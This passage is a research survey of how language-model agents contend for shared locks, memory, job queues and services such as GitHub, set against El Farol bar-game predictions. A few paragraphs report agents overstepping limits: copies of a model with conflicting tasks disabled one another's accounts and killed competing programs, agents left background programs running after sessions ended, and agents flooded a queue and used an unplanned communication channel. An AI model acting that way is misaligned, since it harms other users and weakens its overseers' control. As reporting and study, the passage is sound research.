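Some developers and researchers have given agents real programming or office work on shared files, processors or memory, where one agent's use of a resource delays the others. These experiments fall between games and deployment because the agents contend for real resources, but usually one experimenter owns all the agents and chooses their tasks.

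### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, which makes a code editor, wanted to know whether many agents could build one large program together. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes its first attempt. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, and only one agent could hold the lock at a time, to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

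Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some held it too long or never released it, and some crashed while holding it. Others tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock. Lin's second post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in February, put the throughput at that of one to three agents and added that more prompting hadn't helped.

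If an agent working alone holds the lock for a share s of its time, any number of agents sharing that lock can do at most 1/s times the work of one. The group is therefore limited to the work of two or three agents if each holds the lock for a half or a third of its time. For all 20 to keep working, each can hold it for at most 5% of the time, or 30 seconds in a ten-minute task. An agent that takes the lock before deciding what to do can easily exceed that, since each step requires a call to the model. If an agent never releases the lock, all the others eventually stop.

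Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Cursor got better results by dividing the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them on their own copies of the code without communicating with each other. The final system ran hundreds of agents and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

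Even then, the agents competed for other resources. Hundreds of them compiled the program at once on one large machine, which made the disk the bottleneck. Git and Cargo, the tools they used to track changes and build the program, also have shared locks. Throughput was several times higher in a later run, where the agents split the program into many separate packages and spent far less time waiting for compilation.

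Cursor is reporting on its own product research and hasn't published the measurements behind it. Lin doesn't say how many times the 20-agent trial ran or how he measured throughput. Cursor also changed the models and prompts along with the coordination method, so the improvement can't all be credited to removing the lock.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Agents wait less when each lock covers less of the shared work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from February 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed that task, Git forced the second agent to pick a different one. Each lock covered only one task, so the other agents could keep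 working.

Over two weeks, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini reports that their changes often conflicted, but that the agents usually resolved the conflicts themselves. He reports no trouble with waiting for locks.

The arrangement worked as long as there were many separate problems to fix. But compiling the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents didn't help. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for the rest, which led different agents to run into different bugs.

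Copies of a model have the same difficulty in games that reward them for choosing differently. But the compiler agents didn't learn to choose differently, because the test software did the randomizing for them. The project had no control, such as a run with one or four agents, so it can't show how much the extra agents helped.

Controlled experiments also find that coding agents perform worse when they work in parallel. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared parallel coding agents with a single-agent baseline. Agents unaware of each other succeeded in 51% to 54% of cases when their tasks complemented each other, but in only 10% to 16% when the tasks contradicted each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment with more than 650 software tasks in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their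 capability when they worked in pairs.

### Locks that software manages

Cursor's agents handled their locks badly, so correct handling might have solved the problem. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with software that took and released the locks automatically. They designed ten pairs of tasks to conflict and ran each pair ten times, in a simulated office and on a live test cluster, a system that runs and manages online services.

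When the two agents worked at the same time without coordination, they finished about 1.5 times as fast as when they worked one after the other, but only 13% of trials ended in a correct state. With automatic locks, far more trials ended correctly, but the speedup fell to 1.04 times. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average.

The agents deadlocked because they typically begin by reading widely, and the software locked everything an agent read until it finished its task. When each agent then tried to change something the other had read, neither could continue. Databases use the same kind of lock without much trouble because their operations take milliseconds, while an agent may spend minutes calling a model. Better lock handling would therefore have removed Cursor's abandoned locks, but probably not all of the waiting.

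Lyu and colleagues got better results by letting agents continue and notifying them when something they had read changed. An agent could then redo only the affected part of its work. This approach was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence, with a success rate within about five percentage points.

In one of their cases, which involved no overload, an agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software while another agent made a test copy of one of those services. The first agent had listed the services to fix before the copy existed, and the second copied the faulty version just before the repair. Both reported success, but the faulty copy remained. El Farol can't produce this kind of failure, because visitors to the bar don't change anything that later visitors depend on.

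Because the experimenters chose pairs that conflict, the 13% success rate doesn't indicate how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary use.

### Full memory and idle processors

Agents that never touch the same files can still compete for the resources of the computer they run on. In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 programming and system tasks at once on a machine with four gigabytes of memory, after excluding tasks that the model couldn't complete within the time limit. They compared three ways of running the agents' commands.

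| Method | Tasks completed, of 75 | Total time | Average memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every command immediately | 64 | 57 minutes | 15% |
| Reserve each task's peak memory in advance | 75 | 114 minutes | 13% |
| Delay commands until there is room | 75 | 54 minutes | 37% |

Without scheduling, eleven tasks failed even though memory use averaged only 15%, or somewhat more with the failed tasks included. The agents needed a lot of memory for short periods that sometimes coincided, so a forecast based on average demand would not have predicted the failures.

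The scheduler could spread out peaks in demand by delaying commands, without the agents' cooperation, because a delayed command looks the same to an agent as a slow one. The agents did have to estimate how much memory each command would need, and the scheduler corrected those estimates based on earlier commands.

Contention can also mislead an agent without making anything fail. *TideSand* (2026) describes agents that time several versions of a program and keep the fastest. If other agents are using the processor during one of the tests, the agent may keep a slower version. In the paper's measurements, contention raised some scores and lowered others on the same task.

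*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent itself can manage the load. Each of five commercial or open-weight models, running in a standard coding scaffold, received 10 or 20 tasks over time on a machine with four processors and eight gigabytes of memory. It could do the tasks itself or start helper agents. As a control, the same system did each task separately, with the whole machine available.

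On the 20-task workloads, all five systems scored 13 to 23 percentage points lower than in the control. Most of the loss came from tasks that the systems never started, didn't finish in time or finished only after exceeding the memory limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 48% of its tasks unclaimed. Claude Opus 5 claimed all of its tasks but exceeded the memory limit in 20% of its runs.

Zhu and colleagues also used a fixed rule, instead of GLM-5.3's own decisions, to set how many tasks to run. The model still solved the tasks. The table shows average scores.

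| How many tasks run at once | 10-task workloads | 20-task workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Always two | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| The agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| The agent decides, with extra guidance | 60.2% | 39.2% |

A rule that ignores the workload did about as well as the agent. Under all four policies, median processor use stayed below 30% while tasks were waiting, so the machine had room for more work at least some of the time. The extra guidance made the agent claim more of the 20 tasks but lowered its score.

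In three identical runs of a separate 30-task workload, Kimi-K3 completed all 30 tasks twice and only six the other time, when it worked on one task at a time. The 20-task results come from five workloads, so small differences between policies could be due to chance. The control also gave each task more computing capacity, so part of the loss comes from having a smaller share of the machine rather than from managing it badly.

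### Queues, clusters and live laboratories

Agents can flood a service as well as underuse one. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents submitted work to a job queue with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per accepted job.

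This is the closest real counterpart to overload in El Farol, but it doesn't require many decisions to go to the bar. If thirty agents each decided once to write such a program, the programs would send 2.4 million requests in about 45 minutes. Anthropic doesn't say how many agents were in this run or compare them with ordinary software clients.

Whether agents poll this way depends partly on their scaffold. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents on a computing cluster sent its scheduler 1.7 times as many queries per job as people did, often in tight loops. In *Athanor* (2026), by contrast, research agents submit a job and wait for the result without using any tokens. Processors in that project spent less than 1% of their time idle waiting for their agents.

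*RSI Arena* (2026) put ten research agents on a shared cluster of 64 graphics processors. Each agent could hold up to 16 at a time, so four agents could fill the cluster while the other six waited. A control without crowding would have needed 160 processors. The platform charged every model call and every hour of processor time to an agent's budget. Few other testbeds charge agents for using a scarce resource.

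Other live experiments are more useful for discovering failures than for measuring them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had different owners and shared a chat server. One researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, while Agyemang and colleagues give a range of 50,000 to 500,000 for a single coding session. The background programs that agents started and never stopped may be a bigger problem, because they keep using the server after the conversation ends. *Agents of Chaos* had no control condition and wasn't designed to estimate how often any of this happens.

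The AI Village, a longer trial, has run every weekday since April 2025, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. By the end of that year, 11 agents were running at once, sharing a group chat and working toward open-ended goals such as organizing an event. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. Each agent has its own computer, so the Village provides little evidence about competition for machines. The trials with real money, such as Anthropic's marketplace, have a similar limit because the agents bargained over goods instead of competing for a service's capacity.

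### How these failures compare with overload

The most common failure in the El Farol experiments was too many players going at once. Agents sharing real resources sometimes overload them too, but they also fail in ways that counting overloads can't reveal.

| Failure | Where it happened | Closest equivalent in El Farol |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Anthropic's job queue | Overload |
| Memory demands that coincide | The 75 tasks on one machine | Overload, though average demand was low |
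| Duplicated work | The compiler project | Everyone making the same choice |
| Tasks left waiting beside idle processors | AOS-Bench | Empty places, which overload rates ignore |
| Waiting for a lock, or an abandoned lock | Cursor | None, because every place is free again next round |
| A wrong result although nothing is full | The test cluster | None |

The type of failure probably depends on how agents get access. An agent loses almost nothing by adding another request to a queue, which encourages flooding. A lock excludes all other agents for as long as one agent holds it, so even a few slow agents can leave the rest idle.

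The bar game would come closer to this with a small change that let players who go keep their places until they choose to leave, as philosophers keep their forks in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment. The experimenter could then count idle places and overlong stays as well as overloads. If the players also had other work to do between visits, they might leave a place occupied because they were busy with that work, as Cursor's agents seem to have done.

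### Replacing the models with scripts

None of these experiments fully separates the effects of the model from those of the load and the surrounding software. Scripted clients, which are ordinary programs that use the shared resource in a fixed way, would provide the missing comparison.

Researchers have already built most of the components for these experiments. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) had between 2 and 32 scripted agents rewrite the same file at once. All but one of the agents ran into a conflict, so this failure can occur without language models. A planner that scheduled the edits prevented every conflict. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), scripted agents competed for tasks with and without locks, and the software that analyzes their logs also works on the logs of real agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) replayed the recorded memory use of three coding sessions,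 which together needed about 1,233 megabytes but had only 1,100. The operating system killed one session, but all three finished when the low-priority sessions were slowed instead.

A good testbed would add live agents to the same setting. The shared resource has to be a real bottleneck, and the agents should run in unmodified commercial scaffolds and work for several owners. Their prompts shouldn't turn the situation into a puzzle about sharing. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is a useful example. One agent's six jobs fill both graphics processors on a cluster for the whole session. The agents' prompt has an instruction to act as the situation calls for, with no mention of cooperation or competition.

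Suppose eight owners each run five coding agents on their own projects and earn money for finished work. All 40 agents send their test jobs to one server. A job takes two minutes, and an agent spends about four minutes on other work between jobs, so without waiting, the agents would have about 13 jobs running at once on average. If the server could run 20 jobs at once, the agents would rarely wait and would finish about 1,600 jobs in four hours. If it could run only ten, they would finish at most 1,200 in that time.

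The experimenter first records each agent working alone. A scripted client then sends the same jobs with the same pauses, waits for each answer before continuing, and follows the scaffold's usual retry rule. The client can't react to crowding by submitting duplicates, checking more often or switching to other work. Live agents and scripted clients, each run with 20 places and with 10, might give the following results, which are invented for illustration.

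| Distinct jobs finished in four hours | 20 places | 10 places | Loss from crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted clients | 1,600 | 1,150 | 450 |
| Live agents | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |

In this example, the load and the fixed software account for a loss of 450 jobs, and the models' reactions to crowding account for another 250. If live agents lost no more than the scripts, those reactions would make little difference, and a forecaster could use the scripts alone. The 20-place condition also tests the scripts, which should match the live agents when there is no crowding to react to.

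The experimenter should count finished coding tasks for the live agents too, because an agent that combined two test jobs into one would complete fewer jobs without doing any worse.

If the 250-job estimate varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 250, ten repeats would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. The live runs would take 3,200 agent-hours. The compiler project's 16 agents cost about $3.70 an hour each if they ran around the clock for two weeks. At that rate, the models for this experiment would cost about $12,000.

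The same testbed could show whether the games predict anything. An experimenter would have five models play El Farol, rank them by how often they overload the bar, and then repeat the server experiment with each model separately. If the game is predictive, the models that overload the bar most often should also add the most to the loss on the server. A perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 120. A good match would support using the game to compare models, but not using its overload percentages as predictions.

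### Owners with different goals

Most of the agents in these experiments shared an owner and a goal. Cursor could appoint planners when its agents conflicted, but nobody has that authority over agents from many companies.

Conflicting goals can change the agents' behavior considerably. In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to convert the same program to a different language. None knew about the others at first. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Each model was run 120 times. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each run had only three agents, and their tasks could not be reconciled, unlike those of agents that only want the same processor for a few minutes.

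Using models from several companies may add difficulties, but the evidence is weak. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) tried merging pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at around the same time. The changes conflicted in 41.7% of pairs from different agent products and 19.8% of pairs from the same product. Among repositories that had both kinds of pair, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. The paper doesn't claim that mixing products causes conflicts.

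### Contention that operators remove

Operators can avoid many of these problems simply by not sharing resources between agents. Carlini gave every agent its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. Cursor now gives each of its cloud agents a separate virtual machine, because agents on a user's computer compete for its resources. According to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), a conference program describing the system, these agents produce more than 30% of the code changes that Cursor merges internally.

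A testbed built around one crowded computer may therefore measure a bottleneck that owners already pay to avoid. But even agents on separate machines still have to combine their changes in one repository. In Anthropic's trials with 10 to 80 agents, each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them shared a repository. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 requests to merge code and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 merged most of its requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

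Owners also can't avoid every shared service by spending more money. A company can rent 100 machines for 100 agents, but the agents may all still call the same model provider, download from the same public repository and query the same website. These services are the most useful bottlenecks to test but also the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory, because most of the competing demand comes from people and programs outside the experiment.

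## What has been observed among deployed agents

Shared services are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but some of the companies that run them publish records of their growth and failures. The records from GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, are unusually detailed. Coding agents belonging to many different owners read code on GitHub, submit changes and run tests on its machines, so its users resemble a deployed agent population more closely than any testbed does.

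In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) says the main reason is agentic development, in which agents do much of the coding, and that this accelerated sharply in the second half of December 2025.

Merged pull requests are probably the most reliable measure of this growth. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and a project merges it by accepting it. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gave an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month. The total for the twelve months to September 2026 was 1.3 billion, or about 108 million a month, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the next annual report. Agents started 17% of new pull requests in March 2026 and more than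 40% in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March.

Agents don't account for all of the growth. If they opened exactly 40% of September's pull requests, the total that month was 275 million, compared with about 108 million in March. Pull requests with no sign of an agent would have risen from about 90 million to 165 million. The 165 million is an upper limit because the agents' share was above 40%, and some of these pull requests may come from agents that leave no trace.

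Commit counts are harder to interpret. GitHub reported a monthly peak of 1.4 billion commits in April and 2.9 billion in August, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) gives 7.4 billion for September. The annual report gives a total of 34.3 billion for the year to September. With September's figure included, the total would be only 28.8 billion even if every month through April had matched April's peak and every month from May to August had matched August's figure. The monthly figures therefore probably don't all measure the same thing, and part of the fivefold rise since April may come from a change in how commits are counted.

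The figures for 2025 have a similar problem. GitHub's 2025 report counted nearly one billion commits for that year, while Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) cites a total of 12.9 billion from the 2026 report. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish article based on reporting by The Information, forecasts about fourteenfold growth in commits in 2026, apparently based on the smaller total. By the newer count, commits grew 2.7-fold in a year.

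### The causes that GitHub gives for its outages

GitHub also explains its outages in monthly reports. The January 2026 report describes two incidents, and the reports from January through August describe 50 in total. The table sorts them by the main cause GitHub gives. Several incidents had more than one cause, so a few could reasonably go in a different row.

| Main cause | Incidents | Example |
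|---|---|---|
| Configuration, deployments, migrations, bugs and faulty automation | 27 | A new setting caused a flood of rewrites to stored user settings (February 9) |
| Failure of an upstream service | 8 | A model provider had an outage (June 16) |
| Ordinary traffic or too little capacity | 5 | Traffic reached a new peak (August 17) |
| Failed credentials or an expired certificate | 3 | Machines that run tests lost their connection (July 19) |
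| Rate limits inside GitHub | 3 | A limit meant for one installation applied to everybody (April 9) |
| Abnormal anonymous traffic | 2 | Scrapers overloaded the search service (April 27) |
| Failover, the switch to a backup system | 2 | The backup database couldn't accept changes (February 2) |
| Retries | 0 | Retries made at least three incidents worse |
| Coding agents | 0 | None |

GitHub doesn't attribute any of the 50 incidents to coding agents. Agents may still have contributed to some of them, because GitHub names the event that set off each failure, and growth in traffic may already have left the system close to its limits. In its May 2026 report, GitHub says that AI-assisted and agentic development drives much of that growth.

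Growth can also cause failures indirectly. On April 23, a new traffic-balancing mechanism that GitHub had introduced to support its growth caused the servers that look up network addresses to fail. The table lists this as a configuration failure, although GitHub might not have made the change without the growth. On May 4, a database migration ran for several hours without trouble, then overloaded the database as traffic approached its weekly peak.

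Retries didn't start any of the incidents but worsened at least three. GitHub's report for March 2026 describes "significant retry amplification" after a service lost access to its data. On August 6, machines that run tests kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already revoked, which delayed valid work. On May 5, GitHub's software didn't apply its backoff rule because the error had a different code from the one that triggers it.

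The number of incidents didn't keep pace with growth either. GitHub reported ten in April, five in August, two in September despite the record number of commits, and eight in October. These counts aren't fully comparable, because GitHub promised in April to announce small incidents as well as large ones.

### When demand did exceed capacity

The August outages most resemble the overload in the games. According to GitHub's report for August 2026, traffic reached a new peak on August 17, and a helper program that passes network traffic to other services hit its limit without scaling up. Requests piled up until several load balancers, which distribute traffic, ran out of connections. Users then had trouble logging in across many services. A bug made some client software retry far too often, which slowed the recovery further.

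GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) describes the outages on August 6 and August 17 as capacity failures. The August 6 outage began during a routine deployment, which briefly removed some machines from a service that was already close to its limit. GitHub undid the deployment, which confirmed that the deployed code was not at fault.

On August 26, a burst of events hit a nearly full database during the daily peak. GitHub had no automatic way to slow incoming work, so its engineers slowed it by hand. They initially let too much through, then had to restore normal traffic gradually to avoid overloading the database again.

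GitHub's capacity would be difficult to describe with a single number, like C in the El Farol game, because a pull request can involve a dozen systems, including storage, search, permissions and notifications, and any one of them can fill up first. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports that a push, which uploads commits to a repository, can also trigger thousands of reads by software that tests and scans the new code. Most of the requests then come from ordinary software rather than from the agent that decided to push.

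Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, doubts that agents alone explain GitHub's troubles. According to data he obtained from GitHub in spring 2026, load rose about 3.5-fold over two years, which he doesn't consider extreme for most services. He points to GitHub's old software, its large organization and a difficult move to Microsoft's Azure data centers. He adds that the competitors GitLab and Bitbucket failed less often, although their load presumably grew too.

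That comparison would be strong evidence against blaming agents if the competitors' load had grown as fast as GitHub's, but Gergely gives no figures for the competitors. His 3.5-fold figure also predates the summer's growth. Both accounts could still be right, because agents may have brought much of the additional work, and outages may have followed because GitHub prepared for it too late.

### Automated readers

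The clearest cases of automated overload at GitHub involved scrapers, programs that copy large numbers of pages. In its report for April 2026, GitHub said that anonymous scrapers using more than 600,000 network addresses sent 30% of the search traffic on April 27, all within about four hours. If the other 70% was spread evenly over the day, the scrapers sent about 2.6 times as many searches as everyone else during those hours. Up to 65% of searches failed in some services.

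Whoever ran the scrapers designed the traffic to avoid GitHub's rate limits. They controlled 600,000 addresses, so a limit on each address did little to stop them. GitHub eventually blocked the traffic and added capacity.

According to GitHub's report for June 2026, automated anonymous traffic slowed pages such as pull requests and software releases on June 8. About 17% of signed-out users' requests to the affected pages failed, with a peak of roughly 34%. Signed-in users noticed nothing, because separate servers handle anonymous visitors. This differs from the El Farol game, in which everyone who goes to the bar faces the same crowding.

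Wikipedia has had similar trouble for longer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which nearby servers keep copies of, while crawlers also request obscure pages that only the main data centers store. The foundation also reported that bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024.

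Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs the Java package registry Maven Central, wrote in 2024 that 1% of network addresses used more than 80% of the registry's bandwidth. Package registries supply ready-made code for other programs, and many build systems download the same files again for every test. A coding agent that runs more tests with such a system increases this traffic, even if it never decides to download anything.

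A typical crawler works through a list of links according to fixed rules. No language model chooses whether to request the next page, so most crawlers aren't agents in the game's sense. Their traffic shows what automated demand can do to a shared service, but it isn't evidence that language models overuse resources.

### Failures and rationing at model providers

An overloaded model provider could affect many agents' owners at once. GitHub's reports record some provider failures because its Copilot assistant sends requests to models from several companies. Provider failures affected several GPT-5 models on May 28, Claude Opus 4.8 on June 16 and Kimi K3 on August 27, when more than half of Kimi K3 requests failed at the peak. GitHub doesn't say whether excess demand caused any of these failures, so they aren't evidence for or against the games' predictions.

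In May, GitHub moved traffic away from the affected models. In August, Copilot's automatic setting sent requests to a different model, so users of that setting weren't affected. GitHub, as the operator, made these choices, whereas agents in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues chose their own roads. An operator can divide diverted traffic among several providers so that it doesn't all go to the next one.

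Providers also ration access. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, partly because some subscribers ran its coding agent around the clock. Earlier that year, the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 75% during nighttime hours in China. In June 2026, GitHub began charging Copilot usage against a credit balance.

A weekly limit reduces total use but may not relieve the busiest hour, because owners can use their whole allowance then. An off-peak discount gives them a reason to run work later, which El Farol players can't do. Credits make each additional request cost something, like the half-point charge for going to the bar, which reduced overload in the four-player game.

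### Who sent the request

An operator can see a request and the account and network address it came from, but usually can't tell whether a person, a model, a timer or a retry rule triggered it, since all four can produce the same request from the same account. Coding agents often leave a mark, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit, but owners can often turn this off.

Estimates of agents' share of contributions depend on how contributions are counted. AI World (2026) reports that human-authored contributions to critical open-source projects rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, but adds that AI tools probably helped with many of them. GitHub's figure of more than 40% covers pull requests that began as an agent's draft, so it may leave out those a person began and an AI tool helped finish.

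GitHub's annual figures also leave out bots it can identify. An agent with its own bot account may therefore be missing from the totals, while the work of an agent that uses its owner's account is counted as the owner's.

Identifying abnormal traffic can take time. On April 27, GitHub suspected an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and later described the traffic as scraping. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation revised its traffic figures after finding that bots built to look human had inflated them for May and June. By the revised count, human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year.

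Growth in the number of users can also look like overuse. GitHub reported more than 180 million developers in 2025 and more than 225 million a year later, about 25% more. Commits grew 2.7-fold by the newer count, so commits per developer roughly doubled. But a developer who used to work alone may now run ten agents. In the game, that could be either one player who goes more often or ten new players, and commit counts don't show which.

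Each case calls for a different remedy. When a service's traffic doubles, the operator needs more machines if twice as many people are using it, but needs to fix the retry rule if the same users' software is sending every request twice. The table lists what a log would have to record to tell such cases apart.

| Recorded with each request | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Owner and task | More users from more work per user |
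| What triggered the request: a person, a model, a timer or a testing system | A model's choices from fixed software |
| Attempt number and the service's answer | New demand from retries |
| Model and scaffold versions | The model's effect from that of the surrounding code |
| What the agent knew about the load | Reactions to crowding from coincidence |

Neither GitHub nor a model provider could record all of this alone. The scaffold has the task and the trigger, so it would have to send them as labels with each request. Owners of disguised scrapers wouldn't cooperate, but owners of ordinary agents might if labeled requests received higher limits. The labels wouldn't need to include prompts or code, which many owners want to keep private.

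With such logs, researchers could use an outage as a natural experiment. On August 26, GitHub slowed incoming events while its database recovered. Researchers could compare how many new tasks, retries and helper agents each kind of client started during those hours. If language-model agents reduced their requests more than scripts did, they would be responding to the crowding in a way that fixed software doesn't. Because activity varies by time of day, the researchers would also need data from the same hours on ordinary days.

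### Predictions from the games, compared with the record

The table compares five results from the games with what operators have reported.

| Result in the games | Record from deployed services | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Players keep making too many requests, with overload in most rounds | Rare outages from overload, but no published counts of refused requests by agents | Frequent overload not seen; over-requesting not measurable |
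| Demand swings around capacity as players react to earlier crowding | Peaks that follow working hours | Not seen |
| Some players rarely get access | Long waits for agents at GitHub on April 9 | Seen, but from a software bug |
| Larger models overload the resource more often | No outage data broken down by model | Not measurable |
| Players form opposing groups | No data that link agents' choices over time | Not measurable |

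The large models in Mori and Johnson's four-player games overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. GitHub's five incidents from ordinary load lasted about 31 hours, or 0.5% of the hours from January through August. Adding the two scraping incidents brings the share to 0.7%. A third-party tracker that Gergely cites put GitHub's uptime at about 86% over 90 days in the spring. Even if overload caused all of that downtime, its share of the hours would be only about 14%.

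This comparison may understate how well the games predict agents' behavior, because GitHub's rate limiters routinely refuse excess requests, and a refused request doesn't count as an outage. Agents could be requesting too much in most minutes without anybody outside GitHub knowing. The record therefore contradicts a forecast of frequent outages, but provides little evidence about whether agents try to use more than is available.

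The timing of the outages suggests that people's schedules matter more than feedback among agents. All five load incidents began on weekdays, and four began between 9:40 a.m. and 1:40 p.m. in New York. GitHub's chart of completed test runs dips every week. In El Farol, by contrast, attendance swings because players react to the previous rounds. Feedback among agents could still cause swings over seconds or minutes, but GitHub's monthly figures are too coarse to show them.

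The best documented case of agents going without service is from April 9. About 84% of new sessions for GitHub's own coding agent were delayed, and the longest wait was 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A bug had applied one installation's rate limit to all users. A client software update had also tripled or quadrupled the requests to an internal service, which used up the limit sooner. Because the limit applied to everyone, the delayed agents had not lost a competition for access.

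Agents also run into ordinary rate limits. DonanımHaber reports that Peter Steinberger, founder of the agent program OpenClaw, complained that it often hits GitHub's limits and that GitHub's system isn't designed for agents. Without records for individual agents, it's unclear whether the same ones are repeatedly denied access, which would have to happen for this to match starvation in the games.

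Better models may increase demand because owners give more work to agents that can finish it, an effect that El Farol leaves out. GitHub's activity began to rise in January 2026 and jumped around June, about when better models and agents that can work for several days appeared. More capable models could therefore produce more overload, as Mori and Johnson predict, even if each agent coordinated better than before.

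These agents also run on many different models. In September, paying Copilot users chose among 47 models, up from 29 in May. No single model received as much as 25% of the requests for which developers picked the model themselves. This variety should make it harder for one model's habits to dominate total demand, although different models can share habits and different agents can share retry code.

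GitHub's reports describe nothing like the opposing groups in Johnson's simulation. The 600,000 addresses in the April incident carried matching identifying information, which suggests a single operator rather than independent programs that had formed a group. In a July 2026 incident, a large agent population communicated through a channel nobody had planned, so it isn't safe to assume that agents can't communicate, as the El Farol games by Mori and Johnson do.

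### Rising demand and operators who respond

The experimenters fix the number of players in advance, so the games can't show what happens when a population grows. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents share 500 places and each independently goes 45% of the time, so overload is very rare. If 1,100 agents share the same places and behave the same way, overload occurs in about 37% of rounds, and with 1,200 it occurs in about 99%.

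Operators add capacity at the same time. GitHub had added more than three million processor cores by the time it explained the August outages, and four million over the year as a whole. What matters is how fast demand grows relative to capacity. If u is the share of capacity in use today, and demand and capacity grow by g and h a month, demand reaches capacity after

t = ln(1/u) / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]

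months. GitHub's merged pull requests grew by about 10% a month between April and August. A service that is 60% full, with demand growing at that rate and capacity at 5% a month, has about 11 months left. If demand grows by 20% a month instead, it has less than four. An error in the growth rate can therefore ruin a forecast even when the model of agents' choices is correct.

Average growth doesn't capture bursts either. The scrapers on April 27 raised search traffic to roughly 3.6 times its normal level for a few hours, again assuming even traffic. An operator who had planned for average growth would have had far too few machines that afternoon.

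When a burst arrives, operators intervene, so users alone don't determine the outcome. On August 17, GitHub blocked the requests that were setting off retries and shut down the overloaded load-balancer processes, and most services recovered immediately. It has since begun to set limits and budgets for retries between its services.

An experimenter could add such an operator to the bar game as a program that watches attendance and can turn players away, raise the price or open another room. Each of these responses would need a delay, because GitHub's engineers took hours to find the right throttle on August 26. The experimenter could record refused attempts separately from overloads. If a group of models rarely overloaded the bar but had most of its requests refused, the results would resemble GitHub's published record, and the log would also contain the refusals that GitHub doesn't publish.

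## Earlier game experiments that were checked against the field

Records from deployed services are still not detailed enough to test most predictions from the language-model games. Economists have spent much longer checking whether people's behavior in experimental games predicts what they do elsewhere, and their results give a rough base rate for how often it does.

Most of these checks concern social-preference games, in which players can give up money to benefit others. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, list 26 earlier studies that compared people's choices in such games with their behavior outside the laboratory. Seven found a correlation, five found none, and 14 had mixed results. The published version (2018) adds a meta-analysis, in which 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant and the average correlation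 was 0.14.

The games probably do predict something, because only about 5% of the correlations should be significant if they predicted nothing. But a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2% of the variation between people. If you pick two players at random and guess that the one who was more generous in the game is also more generous in the field, you'll be right about 54% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves. Even this may be too high, since Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez point out that researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

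They also ran their own experiment, in which participants played seven games with stakes of about £10. On another day, as participants left the laboratory, they faced one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody. Their choices in the games didn't significantly explain their behavior in any of the situations or their own reports of past good deeds.

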